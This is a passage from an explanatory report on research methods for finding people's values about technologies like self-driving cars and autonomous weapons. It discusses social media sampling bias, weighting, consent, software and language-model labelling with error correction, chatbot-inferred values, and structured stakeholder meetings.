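A small group of users also writes a disproportionate share of comments. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Facebook users respond to fake news, cites earlier research in which the most active 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of the comments and the top 10% wrote 66.8%. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) examined posts, likes and comments on several platforms and found that the inequality on each one was stable over time.

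When a few people write most of the posts, counting posts can reverse the ranking of values. Suppose 100 people discuss self-driving cars. Five care about autonomy and write 60 posts each, while the other 95 care about safety and write one post each. The count is then 300 posts for autonomy and 95 for safety, even though most of the people care about safety.

| | Posts | Share of posts | People | Share of people |
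|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 300 | 76% | 5 | 5% |
| Safety | 95 | 24% | 95 | 95% |

A researcher who counts posts will report that autonomy is the dominant value. If she treats the 395 posts as independent opinions, the standard margin of error will be about four percentage points, so the result will look precise. A random sample of posts won't help, because about three quarters of it will come from the same five people.

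The remedy is to count people rather than posts, which requires keeping an account identifier with each post. A researcher could also cap the number of posts from each account. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) gives some reason to expect a cap to work. In the news comments it analysed, the inequality came mainly from a few people who commented far more than their share, while most commenters contributed close to an equal share.

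Counting people loses some information too. The five may write so much because they are disabled and a self-driving car would change their lives, or because they enjoy arguing. Researchers can't tell which from a count of sixty posts. It is best to report both columns and read some of the five people's posts before deciding what to make of them.

### Accidents, algorithms and jokes

An accident can quickly change what people write about. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after incidents with autonomous vehicles, which found that the share of negative tweets about the vehicles rose after fatal crashes. A study that collected its data in the two weeks after a fatal crash would find a lot about safety.

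Posts written after a crash are worth keeping, because a crash can make people notice a value they had taken for granted. After a death, they may start to ask who will answer for it. Surges in posts therefore help researchers identify values, but they are a poor basis for ranking them. Researchers who want to rank values should plot how often each one appears per week and check whether the ranking stays the same when they leave out the weeks after a crash.

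Platforms also decide which posts people see. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to get a reaction, with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side, although users did not prefer the political posts it chose. People reply to what they see, so anger in a sample of replies may partly come from the ranking. A researcher who selects the "top" comments on a page adds more of the same bias.

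Jokes are hard to interpret, even for careful readers. One New Zealander asked whether a self-driving car could take the children to school "so you can have a lie in". Shammut and colleagues placed the comment under freedom and said such cars would grant children their right to independent mobility. The commenter did not mention children's rights, and may have been serious or making fun of lazy parents. Another commenter rejected self-driving cars because no computer would know how much smoke he wanted from his rear wheels. He may be keen on drifting or mocking people who are.

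Earlier comments by the same person, replies from people who know them, and emojis can all help coders tell whether a post is ironic. Li and colleagues deleted emojis and punctuation before their software sorted posts into positive and negative. This is a common way of tidying text, but it removes some of the best clues to irony. When there aren't enough clues, coders need an "unclear" label so that they don't have to assign a value to every joke.

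### Bots and AI-written posts

Some social media accounts present invented people as real. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to post more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made this public in April 2025. Anyone studying the forum's values before then would have counted these stories as personal experience.

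Patterns of activity may not expose automated accounts. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that a very active minority wrote most of the posts and especially the comments, much as on human platforms. Finding this pattern in a dataset therefore doesn't show that people wrote the posts. A well-made automated account that comments twice a week is also harder to exclude than one that posts every two minutes, day and night.

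The wording of a post is also an unreliable sign of whether it expresses a real person's view, because many people now use language models to write down their own opinions. Excluding every post that sounds like a chatbot could remove people who write in a second language and wanted help with grammar. Researchers studying values need to know whether a person holds the view, which they often can't find out without contacting the account's owner. Where automated posting is likely, it is best to treat the posts like fake consultation comments and use them to collect arguments, but not to estimate how many people hold a view.

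### What weighting can repair

Researchers can correct some imbalances by giving more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 80 of 100 people in a sample are under 50 and 20 are older, but the two groups are equally large in the population. Each younger person then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each older person gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

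If 24 of the younger people and 12 of the older ones mention safety, the unweighted share is 36%. The weighted share is (24 × 0.625 + 12 × 2.5) / 100, or 45%. The correction is worth making because a larger share of the older people mentioned safety and the sample had too few of them.

Weighting requires researchers to know who the writers are. Zámečník and colleagues had no information about their commenters' age, sex or education. They supposed that many were older, partly because older people prefer news websites to social networks. They noted that this would fit the comments' negative tone, since other studies had found older people more sceptical. The guess is reasonable, but researchers can't calculate weights from it.

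Weighting is unreliable for very small groups, even when their ages are known. If people aged 60 to 75 made up 15% of the population that Li and colleagues wanted to describe, each of the 802 people that age in their data would have to count nearly nine times. A few unusual people or false birthdays could then change the result for the whole group.

Weighting can represent people who never post only through people who do. For example, older people who post stand in for older people who don't, on the assumption that both groups hold similar values. This assumption is weak because people who write about self-driving cars probably care more about them than people of the same age who don't.

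Researchers usually can't even tell how many people see a post without reacting. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* covered 294,988 people who had commented on Facebook posts, but it had no figures for how many people had viewed each post, so it could not calculate what share of viewers had chosen not to react. Finding out what those silent viewers value requires a survey, an interview or a meeting.

### Access and consent

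Social media data has become harder to get. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended free access for researchers, and Reddit began charging large users of its data. This makes results harder to check, because another team may not be able to collect the same posts. Researchers also have a reason to study whichever platform is cheapest, even if the people whose values they want to learn about use a different one.

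The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data from these platforms. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

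These rights cover only research into systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, elections or public health, so they would not help every study of values. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests. A university team studying whether people fear surveillance by self-driving cars might qualify, but a carmaker studying what its customers think of the steering wheel would not.

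People whose posts researchers can legally access may not have agreed to their use in research. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users for a paper published in 2018 and found that few had known researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research and what it was about. Asking 86,759 people on Weibo for permission is impractical, but a team that reads one small patients' forum can ask its moderators and members.

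Researchers also have to decide how to quote people. Shammut and colleagues replaced commenters' names with initials but printed their exact words. *Automated mobilities and society*, the journal version of their study, states that the Facebook pages were public, so a reader might identify a commenter by searching for the quoted words. Zámečník and colleagues printed the comments in English translation, which makes them harder to search for, but added links to the discussions.

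Quoting a complaint about roundabouts carries little risk for the person who wrote it. The risk is greater for someone with COPD who admits to fellow patients that she still smokes, and who probably did not expect her doctor or insurer to read it. Paraphrasing her comment would protect her better than using her initials, but readers of the study could then no longer check whether the researchers had labelled it correctly. One solution is to publish the paraphrase and have a second coder, bound by the same confidentiality rules, check the original.

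## How well can software find values in large bodies of text?

Two people can label a few hundred comments by hand, but not the 320,469 Weibo posts about autonomous vehicles described in the previous section. For collections of that size, researchers use software to label the text. The simplest programs count words from a list. Others group words that tend to appear together, learn from texts that people have already labelled, or ask a language model which values a text expresses.

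### Value dictionaries

A value dictionary assigns words to values in advance. A program then counts how often the words for each value occur in a text. Two runs on the same text always give the same result, so the method is perfectly reliable, but not necessarily valid.

In *Personal Value Priorities in Autonomous Vehicle Discourse*, Tomas (2022) applied the Personal Values Dictionary, which covers Schwartz's ten basic values, to 24 TED talks and 20,000 Reddit posts about autonomous vehicles. Self-direction, achievement, power, stimulation and conformity had positive scores overall. The talks and posts conflicted on some values, which Tomas took as a sign that professionals and ordinary consumers may see the technology differently.

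Tomas centred the scores on their average, so some values had to come out positive and others negative, whatever the texts were about. A positive score means only that words for that value were more common than words for the average value, and this depends partly on how many everyday words the dictionary lists for it. The difference between talks and posts may come partly from the occasion, since a speaker who wants to inspire an audience will choose different words from someone arguing on a forum, even if they care about the same things.

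Dictionaries typically go wrong because they ignore context. If the words "power" and "control" count towards the value of power, a post about a car that lost power on a hill or had faulty cruise control will count too. "I couldn't care less about status" will count towards status.

Keyword searches also miss values that people express in other words. De Boer (2023), in *Finding values in green hydrogen using topic modelling*, searched scientific articles on hydrogen for keywords for 433 values, and around a thousand articles contained none of them. One of these was about noise from hydrogen installations, which matters a good deal to people who live nearby.

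### Topic models

A topic model takes some account of context by finding sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each set is a topic, in which some words are more probable than others, and the researcher names it. An article can then fall under privacy because it contains several words that usually accompany "privacy", even if it never uses that word.

*Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* (de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin, 2021) gives the example of an article about combining the readings of smart electricity meters. The article's title, keywords and abstract don't mention privacy, but the model placed it under that topic, and the researchers agreed because combining readings is a recognised way to protect households' privacy. Another reader might well have called this a mistake, because the abstract is about planning the electricity grid and describes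 recovering all the individual meter readings, which could just as easily threaten privacy.

Without guidance, a topic model finds the most prominent topics in a collection, which in technical articles are usually technologies. The researchers therefore supplied anchor words to steer a topic towards a chosen value. In 21,731 articles on nuclear energy, the anchor "sustainability" alone produced a topic full of words such as "economics" and "proliferation". Adding "renewable energy" helped, but 293 articles that used words like "sustainable" still fell outside the topic, including one about managing resources. The researchers settled on near-synonyms such as "sustainable", "renewable" and "durable". With these anchors, no article outside the topic mentioned sustainability by name.

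This last check covers only articles that use the obvious words, which a simple keyword search would also have found. The main reason for using a topic model is to find articles that express the value in other words, and the check doesn't measure how well the model does that.

In articles on energy policy, sustainability emerged as a topic in the 1970s, although authors did not use the word until the late 1980s. By 2020 the topic appeared in more than 40% of the articles. A search for the word alone would have dated the value's emergence at least a decade too late. But the researchers acknowledge that the early articles may have been assigned to the topic because of words like "renewable". Someone who recommended renewable energy in 1975 may have been worried mainly about imported oil.

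In the articles on nuclear energy, economic viability was the most common value until the late 1980s, and safety became more prominent afterwards. De Wildt and colleagues warn that safety may not have become more important to people. Engineers may have written about it more because they had found new ways to improve it. The researchers also warn that the result depends on the source of the texts, the length of the period studied and their own idea of what each value means, which shapes their choice of anchors.

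An anchor can also attract the wrong documents. When de Boer used the 433 values as anchors, the topic for "potential" included about a fifth of the hydrogen articles, partly because chemists and engineers write about chemical and electrical potential. The topic for "recognition" included articles about identifying things, such as the less volatile products of a reaction. De Boer found these errors by reading 50 to 100 articles for most topics. The software's measure of quality would not have revealed them, because it reflects how well the topics account for patterns in the words, and words used in these other senses also form patterns.

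### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from texts people have labelled. It adjusts itself until its labels resemble theirs, and researchers then run it on unlabelled texts. It can learn from whole sentences, so in principle it can distinguish a loss of electrical power from a wish for political power.

The best-known set of examples is ValueEval, described in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023). It contains 9,324 arguments from six sources, including an Islamic religious text, a Chinese question-and-answer site and the *New York Times*. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for 54 values, which the researchers grouped into 20 categories.

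The arguments are less varied than the list of sources suggests, because 79% of them came from one collection, in which crowdworkers argued for and against 71 set topics. Some values are also rare, such as privacy, which only about 1.8% of the arguments (roughly 170) express. A program that has to find the value of privacy in comments about self-driving cars would have few examples to learn from, and most of them would be about other topics.

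Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's labels that people consider correct. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the correct labels that the software finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both measures are high. The best entry in the 2023 competition that used ValueEval scored 0.56.

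Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) applied a classifier to a much larger collection in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. They trained it on the predecessor of ValueEval and another labelled dataset, where it scored 0.76, and ran it on Reddit posts and comments from 11,616 communities from January to August 2022. The abstract gives the total as over six million posts, while the body of the paper gives it as nine million posts and comments.

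One program estimated whether a post was relevant to a value, and another estimated whether the post was for or against it. Both are necessary because people also discuss values they oppose. For example, the forum for atheists was among those where tradition came up most, but its members were mostly against it.

Checking the labels was harder because most posts express no value, so people would have had to read many random posts to find a few useful ones. Instead, the researchers selected posts that the software had rated high, medium or low for a value, and asked three annotators to rank them by relevance. The annotators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with one another, where 1 means the same order. The software's rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with the annotators' average. Two annotators also labelled whether posts were for or against a value. They reached a kappa of 0.47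 before discussing their differences, and the software scored an F1 of 0.72 against the labels they agreed on afterwards.

These figures suggest that a post the software confidently labels "security" probably concerns security, but they do not measure how many posts about security it missed. A researcher needs to know that before reporting how common the value is.

Some results are plausible. In forums for US states, for example, tradition came up more often where surveys found more conservatives (correlation 0.55). But when Borenstein and colleagues compared their results for 32 countries with those of a values questionnaire, the average correlation was −0.03, practically none. Havaldar and others had also found no correlation with surveys when they applied word lists to tweets. The researchers suggest that Reddit users may differ from the people who answer questionnaires, and that people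 may react differently online. Mistakes by the classifier could also have hidden a real correlation.

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on texts unlike their training examples. The Reddit software classified members of the monarchism forum as often discussing tradition but opposing it, which is hard to believe. A monarchist who complains that nobody respects the old customs any more is defending tradition in negative words, and a program trained mostly on tidy arguments for and against a proposal could easily mistake the complaint for opposition.

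The selection of posts also affects the results. The researchers dropped posts with fewer than ten upvotes to remove low-quality text, but this probably also removed many sincere posts by people who disagreed with the rest of their forum.

### Language models as annotators

With a language model, researchers no longer need to collect thousands of labelled examples. They write a prompt that defines the values, include the text, and ask which values the text expresses. To look for another value, they can add its definition to the prompt.

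*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label discussions from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers later posted their AI-written comments. For each of 19 values, the model marked whether a comment supported, opposed or did not express it. The model was also given the whole preceding conversation, which should help it interpret replies like "exactly, and that's the problem". People were more likely to change their minds when the values they expressed were close to those of the person arguing with them.

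The researchers treated an unmentioned value as missing evidence, not as a sign of indifference. As evidence of the model's accuracy, they cite earlier studies in which its labels agreed well with people's once weak and strong expressions of a value counted as the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that does well on short social media posts may not do as well on a long argument about ethics.

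Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared several methods with human labels on arguments from debates.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, an older type of classifier | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| BERT, a small language model | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Language model with definitions, context and labelled examples | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

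The last method gave the model the debate topic, the speaker's side, definitions of the values and, where available, similar arguments that people had already labelled. It also averaged several runs. The difference between 0.64 and 0.82 shows how much the set-up can matter. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better even without this help.

The best method found 91% of the values that people had found, but about a quarter of its labels were wrong. Language models typically assign too many labels, because they can plausibly link almost any text to almost any value. For example, a model could label a post about a late bus as security, because the writer wants life to be predictable, or as achievement, because she was on her way to work. This tendency may also explain the loose labels in the European study of news about self-driving cars.

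### When the annotators disagree

All these scores use people's labels as the correct answers, but people often disagree about values. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labelled 50 survey answers in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices on energy policy. After correcting for chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.51 on the topic of each answer but 0.014 on the values, hardly better than random labelling.

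The five annotators gave five different sets of answers, so no program could have matched them all. A language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored an average F1 of 0.217 against them, but it is impossible to tell how much of the low score was due to the model's errors and how much to the annotators' disagreement. The study was small, and annotators can agree much more closely. Their agreement was 0.49 for the dataset that ValueEval extends.

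The two coders in the earlier example show how disagreement limits a score. Each found safety in 55 of 200 passages, but only 40 of those passages were the same. If a program copied coder A perfectly, its precision and recall against coder B would both be 40/55, and its F1 would be 0.73. A program that scored 0.85 against coder B would be better at reproducing coder B's choices, but not necessarily better at identifying safety.

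When annotators disagree, researchers often combine their labels through a vote or a discussion. This removes careless mistakes, and software can score higher against the combined labels than one annotator would against another. But a vote also overrules minority readings. If two of five annotators see a concern for fairness in an answer about energy prices, they may have noticed something the other three missed.

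Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict each annotator's labels separately. They showed the model how that annotator had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of ten answers, including the one it had to classify. For one annotator, this raised the score from 0.228 to 0.444. The approach could help a designer see how different people would read the same complaint, but it won't produce a single count of how many complaints are about fairness.

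### Correcting the counts

Even fairly accurate software can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a program labels 12% of the posts on one forum about self-driving cars as expressing privacy, and 6% of those on another. Its sensitivity is 0.70, so it finds 70% of the posts that really express privacy. Its specificity is 0.95, so it wrongly labels 5% of the posts that don't.

The observed share therefore includes correct labels and false ones:

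observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate for the first forum is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or about 10.8%. For the second, it is 0.01 / 0.65, or about 1.5%. Privacy is therefore seven times as common on the first forum as on the second, although it appeared only twice as common before the correction.

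The reason is easier to see in numbers of posts.

| Out of 10,000 posts | First forum | Second forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that really express privacy | 1,077 | 154 |
| Of these, posts the software finds | 754 | 108 |
| Other posts it labels by mistake | 446 | 492 |
| **Total it labels "privacy"** | **1,200** | **600** |

On the second forum, 82% of the posts labelled as privacy have nothing to do with it. The rarer a value is, the larger the share of its labels that are false. This is a serious problem for designers, because many of the values they might overlook are rare.

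The correction is accurate only if the figures used in it are accurate. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the true share on the second forum would be 3.0%, and if it were 0.94, the share would be zero. Researchers have to label posts by hand to estimate the specificity. With 450 posts that do not express privacy, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so they could not be sure that any posts on the second forum expressed privacy. They would need more than 7,000 such posts to reduce the margin to half a point.

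### How the choice of model can reverse a result

The formula also assumes that the software makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but the rates may differ. Suppose 10% of posts by supporters of self-driving cars and 6% of posts by opponents express a concern for safety, and the software finds 70% of these in each group. But it tends to mistake angry posts for worried ones, and opponents write more angry posts, so it wrongly labels 9% of the opponents' other posts as safety concerns and only 3% of the supporters'. It will report safety concerns in 9.7% of supporters' posts and 12.7% of opponents', which reverses the true order. A different model, or a prompt that warned against confusing anger with worry, might correct this.

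In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models and a range of prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About one in three conclusions was wrong even with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models. Some errors were false discoveries, and in others a real difference disappeared or changed direction. A researcher who tried several reasonable prompts and kept the one with the most interesting result could therefore find support for almost anything, perhaps without meaning to.

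The best protection is to have people label a separate random sample from each group the study compares. In the example, if the researchers drew 1,000 posts by opponents and the software labeled 127 of them "safety" while people labeled 60, the software's figure would be 6.7 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 12.7% gives 6.0%. In a sample of 1,000 posts by supporters, people would label 100 "safety" and the software 97, so the corrected figure would be 10.0%. The margins of error are about two points or less, small enough to show that safety is more common among supporters.

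This correction works with any model and any prompt, as long as the sample is random and the researchers accept the hand labels as correct. A poor model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The software may also not be worth using. For the opponents, the 1,000 hand labels alone would have given a slightly more precise answer.

Researchers should also choose the model and prompt before they see how the groups compare. If they use hand-labelled posts to improve the prompt, they need to test it on different ones, because a prompt usually does best on the posts used to improve it.

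### Letting people name the values

Dictionaries, anchor words, labelled datasets and prompts that define values all limit the software to values that somebody chose beforehand, so counting more accurately won't find any that were left out.

In Axies, a method that Liscio and colleagues published in 2021, software chooses which texts people read, and the people name the values. The program first turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shows an annotator the text that is furthest in meaning from everything she has read so far. She decides which value lies behind the text, and either adds a new value to her list, with some keywords, or moves on. Later, several annotators compare their lists and merge the values that mean the same thing.

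Choosing texts that are unlike those already read saves a lot of reading. If 900 out of 1,000 people say that wind turbines are ugly, a random sample will consist mostly of complaints about the view. Axies shows the annotator a few of these complaints and then moves on to different texts, so she is more likely to find the one from a person worried about who will own the turbines.

Liscio and colleagues tested the method on opinions about COVID-19 measures and sustainable energy. Six annotators drew up lists of values, which two policy experts and 52 crowdworkers assessed. The values suited their contexts, the crowdworkers could understand them, and different annotators produced consistent lists.

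This is a good answer to the objection that software finds only what its designers tell it to look for, though the values found still depend on what a few annotators notice. The texts they read also can't show how common a value is, because the program is designed to favour unusual texts. It would be sensible to use Axies to list the values and then a language model, with a hand-labelled random sample, to count how often each one appears.

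### What people tell a chatbot

Conversations with chatbots are the newest source of evidence about values. People tell chatbots about their work, families and worries, often in more detail than they would post in public. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested how much a language model could learn about people's values from such conversations. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that used Claude Sonnet 4, and sent an average of 159 messages each. Day had instructions to behave like a good friend, with no mention of values.

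The participants also completed a 57-question survey based on Schwartz's theory, and a language model answered the same questions for them using only their chats. The two sets of scores had a moderate correlation of about 0.58. On a scale from 1 to 6, the model gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two random answers would match 17% of the time and be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough to replace the survey. It tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

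The model's most revealing mistake was to give values low scores when participants hadn't mentioned them. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 but never mentioned it to Day. The model gave it 2, with the explanation that it was "not really something I think about". Another had given caring for nature the highest score, and the model again chose 2. He was surprised that it had not inferred this value from his interest in meditation. A COPD patient might talk to a health chatbot for months about her breathing and never mention privacy, and a model that made the same mistake would rate the privacy of her data as unimportant to her.

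In other cases the model inferred a value from indirect evidence. It used one man's strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school to give him a score for national security. He had never discussed the subject directly, but the score matched the one he had given himself.

When the participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their survey answers and five preferred the model's. The survey is not a perfect standard either. One of the five realised that she had misread some questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle and that the model's stronger answers were closer to the truth.

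Many participants were impressed by what the model had found, but some were also uncomfortable with it. One said she felt "exposed" when she saw a map of the topics from her chats. Another said that Day had seemed like a person but was "taking notes" in the background. A third pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model would learn about only that part of her life. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, and 17 were worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

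Asking people whether such a profile is right may be an unreliable check, because the model's explanations can sway them. The man who had given national security 5 out of 6 began to doubt his own answer when he read the model's explanation. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have led him to discount something he cared about. Yun and colleagues saw it as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. Designers who want to use inferred values should therefore ask people about their values before showing them the model's answer.

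## How does a structured stakeholder meeting draw out values?

Researchers who study posts, documents and chatbot conversations have to interpret whatever people happened to write. In a meeting, they can question the people a system affects, who can answer, object and hear one another. But if the organisers simply ask for values, people tend to answer with words like "privacy", "safety" and "trust", which almost everyone supports and which give a designer very little guidance.

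A structured meeting gives people something specific to react to. Friedman and colleagues suggest asking whether it is all right for a technology to have a certain feature, and why or why not. To explore a conflict, an interviewer can describe two opposing views, with a reason for each, and ask which is closer to the person's own. Interviewers can also change one detail at a time. In a study of public records online, for example, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, then city, neighbourhood, home address and name. Someone who values both openness and privacy has to decide at which point one outweighs the other.

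In most structured meetings, the organisers choose the participants, present the system, and ask what worries or attracts people about it. They then help people name the values behind their answers, look for conflicts between those values, and record the disagreements that remain.

### Choosing the participants

In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues looked for the values that should guide developers of autonomous military systems (*Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, 2023). Value sensitive design has no standard way of choosing stakeholders, so they used Critical Systems Heuristics, a set of questions that Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s. The questions bring out assumptions about who and what a plan takes into account. Ulrich explains in i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems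 heuristics* (2022) that these assumptions always cover only part of what people could consider and always serve some people better than others.

Twelve questions cover whose interests a system serves, who controls it, whose knowledge it relies on and what makes it legitimate. Each has two versions, one about how things are and one about how they ought to be. For example, one question is who represents the people who are harmed by the system but have no part in it, and who ought to represent them. Ulrich and Reynolds call this representative the witness. For a drone that drops bombs, the people who most need a witness are those who live where the bombs will fall.

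The framework separates people who are involved in a system from people who are affected by it, and gives priority to the affected. This differs from separating direct and indirect stakeholders. A soldier who works with the drone is a direct stakeholder, but the Australian team counted soldiers among the affected. A politician who never uses the drone may still be involved. The concerns of affected people also help the organisers decide whom else to invite, such as a medical expert if people worry about their health.

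The team first invited 18 people to interviews, and seven took part. The interviews drew attention to two age groups: people under 25, who have grown up with autonomous systems, and people over 60, who may behave differently from the people whose data trained those systems. The team then invited 46 people to the main meeting, and 17 came. Although the interviews had helped the team see whom it needed, only one of the 16 participants who gave their age was in the oldest group, and 12 of the 17 worked in engineering, law or ethics.

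The meeting included former military experts but no serving soldiers, even though soldiers would have to work beside the machines and a government-funded defence research centre was paying for the project. The researchers considered soldiers important, but including members of the Australian Defence Force would have complicated the university's ethics approval and delayed the project until after its funding ended. They left out people outside Australia for the same reason.

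BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* describes the framework as an aid to reflection, with no fixed procedure, so two teams could answer the same questions sensibly and invite different people. It helps if they publish a list of who should have been there as well as who was, as the Australian researchers did.

### Seventeen people and 51 values

The Australian meeting used a Group Decision Room, an anonymous focus group conducted by computer. Participants normally sit in one room and type, but here they joined a video call and wrote sticky notes on a shared online whiteboard under the names of fruits or animals. Everyone could write at once, and the software kept a record. A junior engineer could contradict a senior one without either knowing who the other was, which should reduce group pressure. But a reader of the notes can't tell whether a worry about civilian deaths came from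 a lawyer or a drone engineer.

The two-hour session began with a discussion of threats to Australia, because what people see as a threat reveals what they want to protect. Participants often mentioned climate change, armed conflict and economic instability, and some added weak government and a lack of social cohesion. They then suggested autonomous systems that could help, with uses ranging from farming and disaster response to missile defence and bombing.

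This broad start let participants raise environmental concerns, which they might not have done if the first question had been about weapons. But the answers also reflected the time, and the same people might have listed different threats a few years earlier. The researchers point out that Australia had recently had severe bushfires and floods, and that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

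Next, participants listed every value they thought relevant to any autonomous system. They came up with 51, on subjects such as learning, reliability, accountability, security and cost. The researchers had given them a list of examples from existing AI principles, which makes the number less impressive. One source for the list was a report by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group on a 2019 workshop for 104 people, some of them from Defence. The researchers acknowledge that when participants named traceability, accountability, control and trust, they may have been picking familiar words from the list.

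The last exercise was more informative. Participants matched values to particular machines, separated essential values from desirable ones, looked for conflicts between them and suggested how to put them into practice. They worked mostly on three machines.

| Machine | Values participants considered important | Some of their suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-planting drone | Integrity, privacy, being easy to build | Limit where it can operate, give it several uses, keep it cheap |
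| Mine-clearing vessel | Reliability, accuracy, safety, transparency, cost, protection of marine life and non-combatants | Test it thoroughly, keep a human in the loop, destroy valuable data if the vessel is lost |
| Bombing drone | Trust, control, reliability, accountability, distinction between combatants and civilians, compliance with the laws of war, explainability, traceability, security, awareness of its limits | Contact a human before an attack, name a person who will answer for the outcome, log decisions, release videos for outside review |

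A general word like "protection" became more specific when people had a particular machine in mind. For the vessel, it included protecting marine life. Participants asked for human control and explainability in the military systems but not in the tree-planting drone. They mentioned privacy only for the tree-planting drone, although a bombing drone also watches people. There were 17 participants and a single session, so they may not have had time to discuss privacy for the other systems.

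The exercise also revealed a conflict between control and response time, because a drone that waits for a person's approval reacts more slowly. Participants considered several technical solutions but concluded that the main cause of the conflict was distrust of what autonomous systems can do. If they were right, a faster radio link would help less than tests that convinced people the drone was reliable. But such tests would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

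The researchers used the vessel and the bombing drone as the basis of a later survey of 1,980 Australians.

### Ranking, discussing and ranking again

In the Australian meeting, people could name as many values as they liked without choosing between them. In the value deliberation process, which Pigmans developed in a 2020 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, participants by contrast rank several options, name the values that each one promotes or threatens, discuss them, and rank the options again. The aim is for people to understand one another's reasons, even if they still disagree.

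Researchers used an online version to study autonomous weapons. They invited 33 experts, and 14 responded, including people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, industry, research, policymaking and a non-governmental organisation. Five of the 14 had seen war or been in a conflict zone. The 14 met in two groups, one of six and one of eight. One person did not fill in the first questionnaire in time and another finished the second before the discussion, so the researchers could use only 12 sets of answers.

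In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. It detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. Participants ranked its possible next actions from most to least acceptable.

| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A. It recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B. It recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
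| E. It uses facial recognition to identify three armed opponents with 99% confidence, tells the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| C. It recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D. It identifies the three opponents as in E and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| F. None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Before the meeting, each participant wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of every option. This gave time to think to people who say little in discussions. The advantages participants listed most often were early warning, the soldiers' safety and a quick response. The disadvantages included reacting too late, identifying the wrong people, trusting the machine too readily and dehumanising the target.

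During the meeting, participants chose relevant values from a list of 16. Eight stood out: accountability, responsibility, explainability, predictability, reliability, proportionality, safety and meaningful human control. The other eight were privacy, trust, fairness, robustness, blame, harm, suffering and human dignity.

When the researchers asked at the end which values were missing, participants named ten more, including distinction, necessity, precaution, accuracy and the mental health of the troops. Distinction is a serious omission, since the scenario is largely about whether the weapon can identify whom it may attack. If the researchers had asked before the discussion, participants could have considered these values in their second ranking.

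The only change between the two rankings was that C and D swapped places. The researchers concluded that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the swap is weak evidence for this. They combined individual rankings with a Borda count, which here adds up the positions people give each option, so the lowest total wins. When one person swaps two neighbouring options, the gap between their totals changes by two points, which can be enough to reverse their order if they are almost level.

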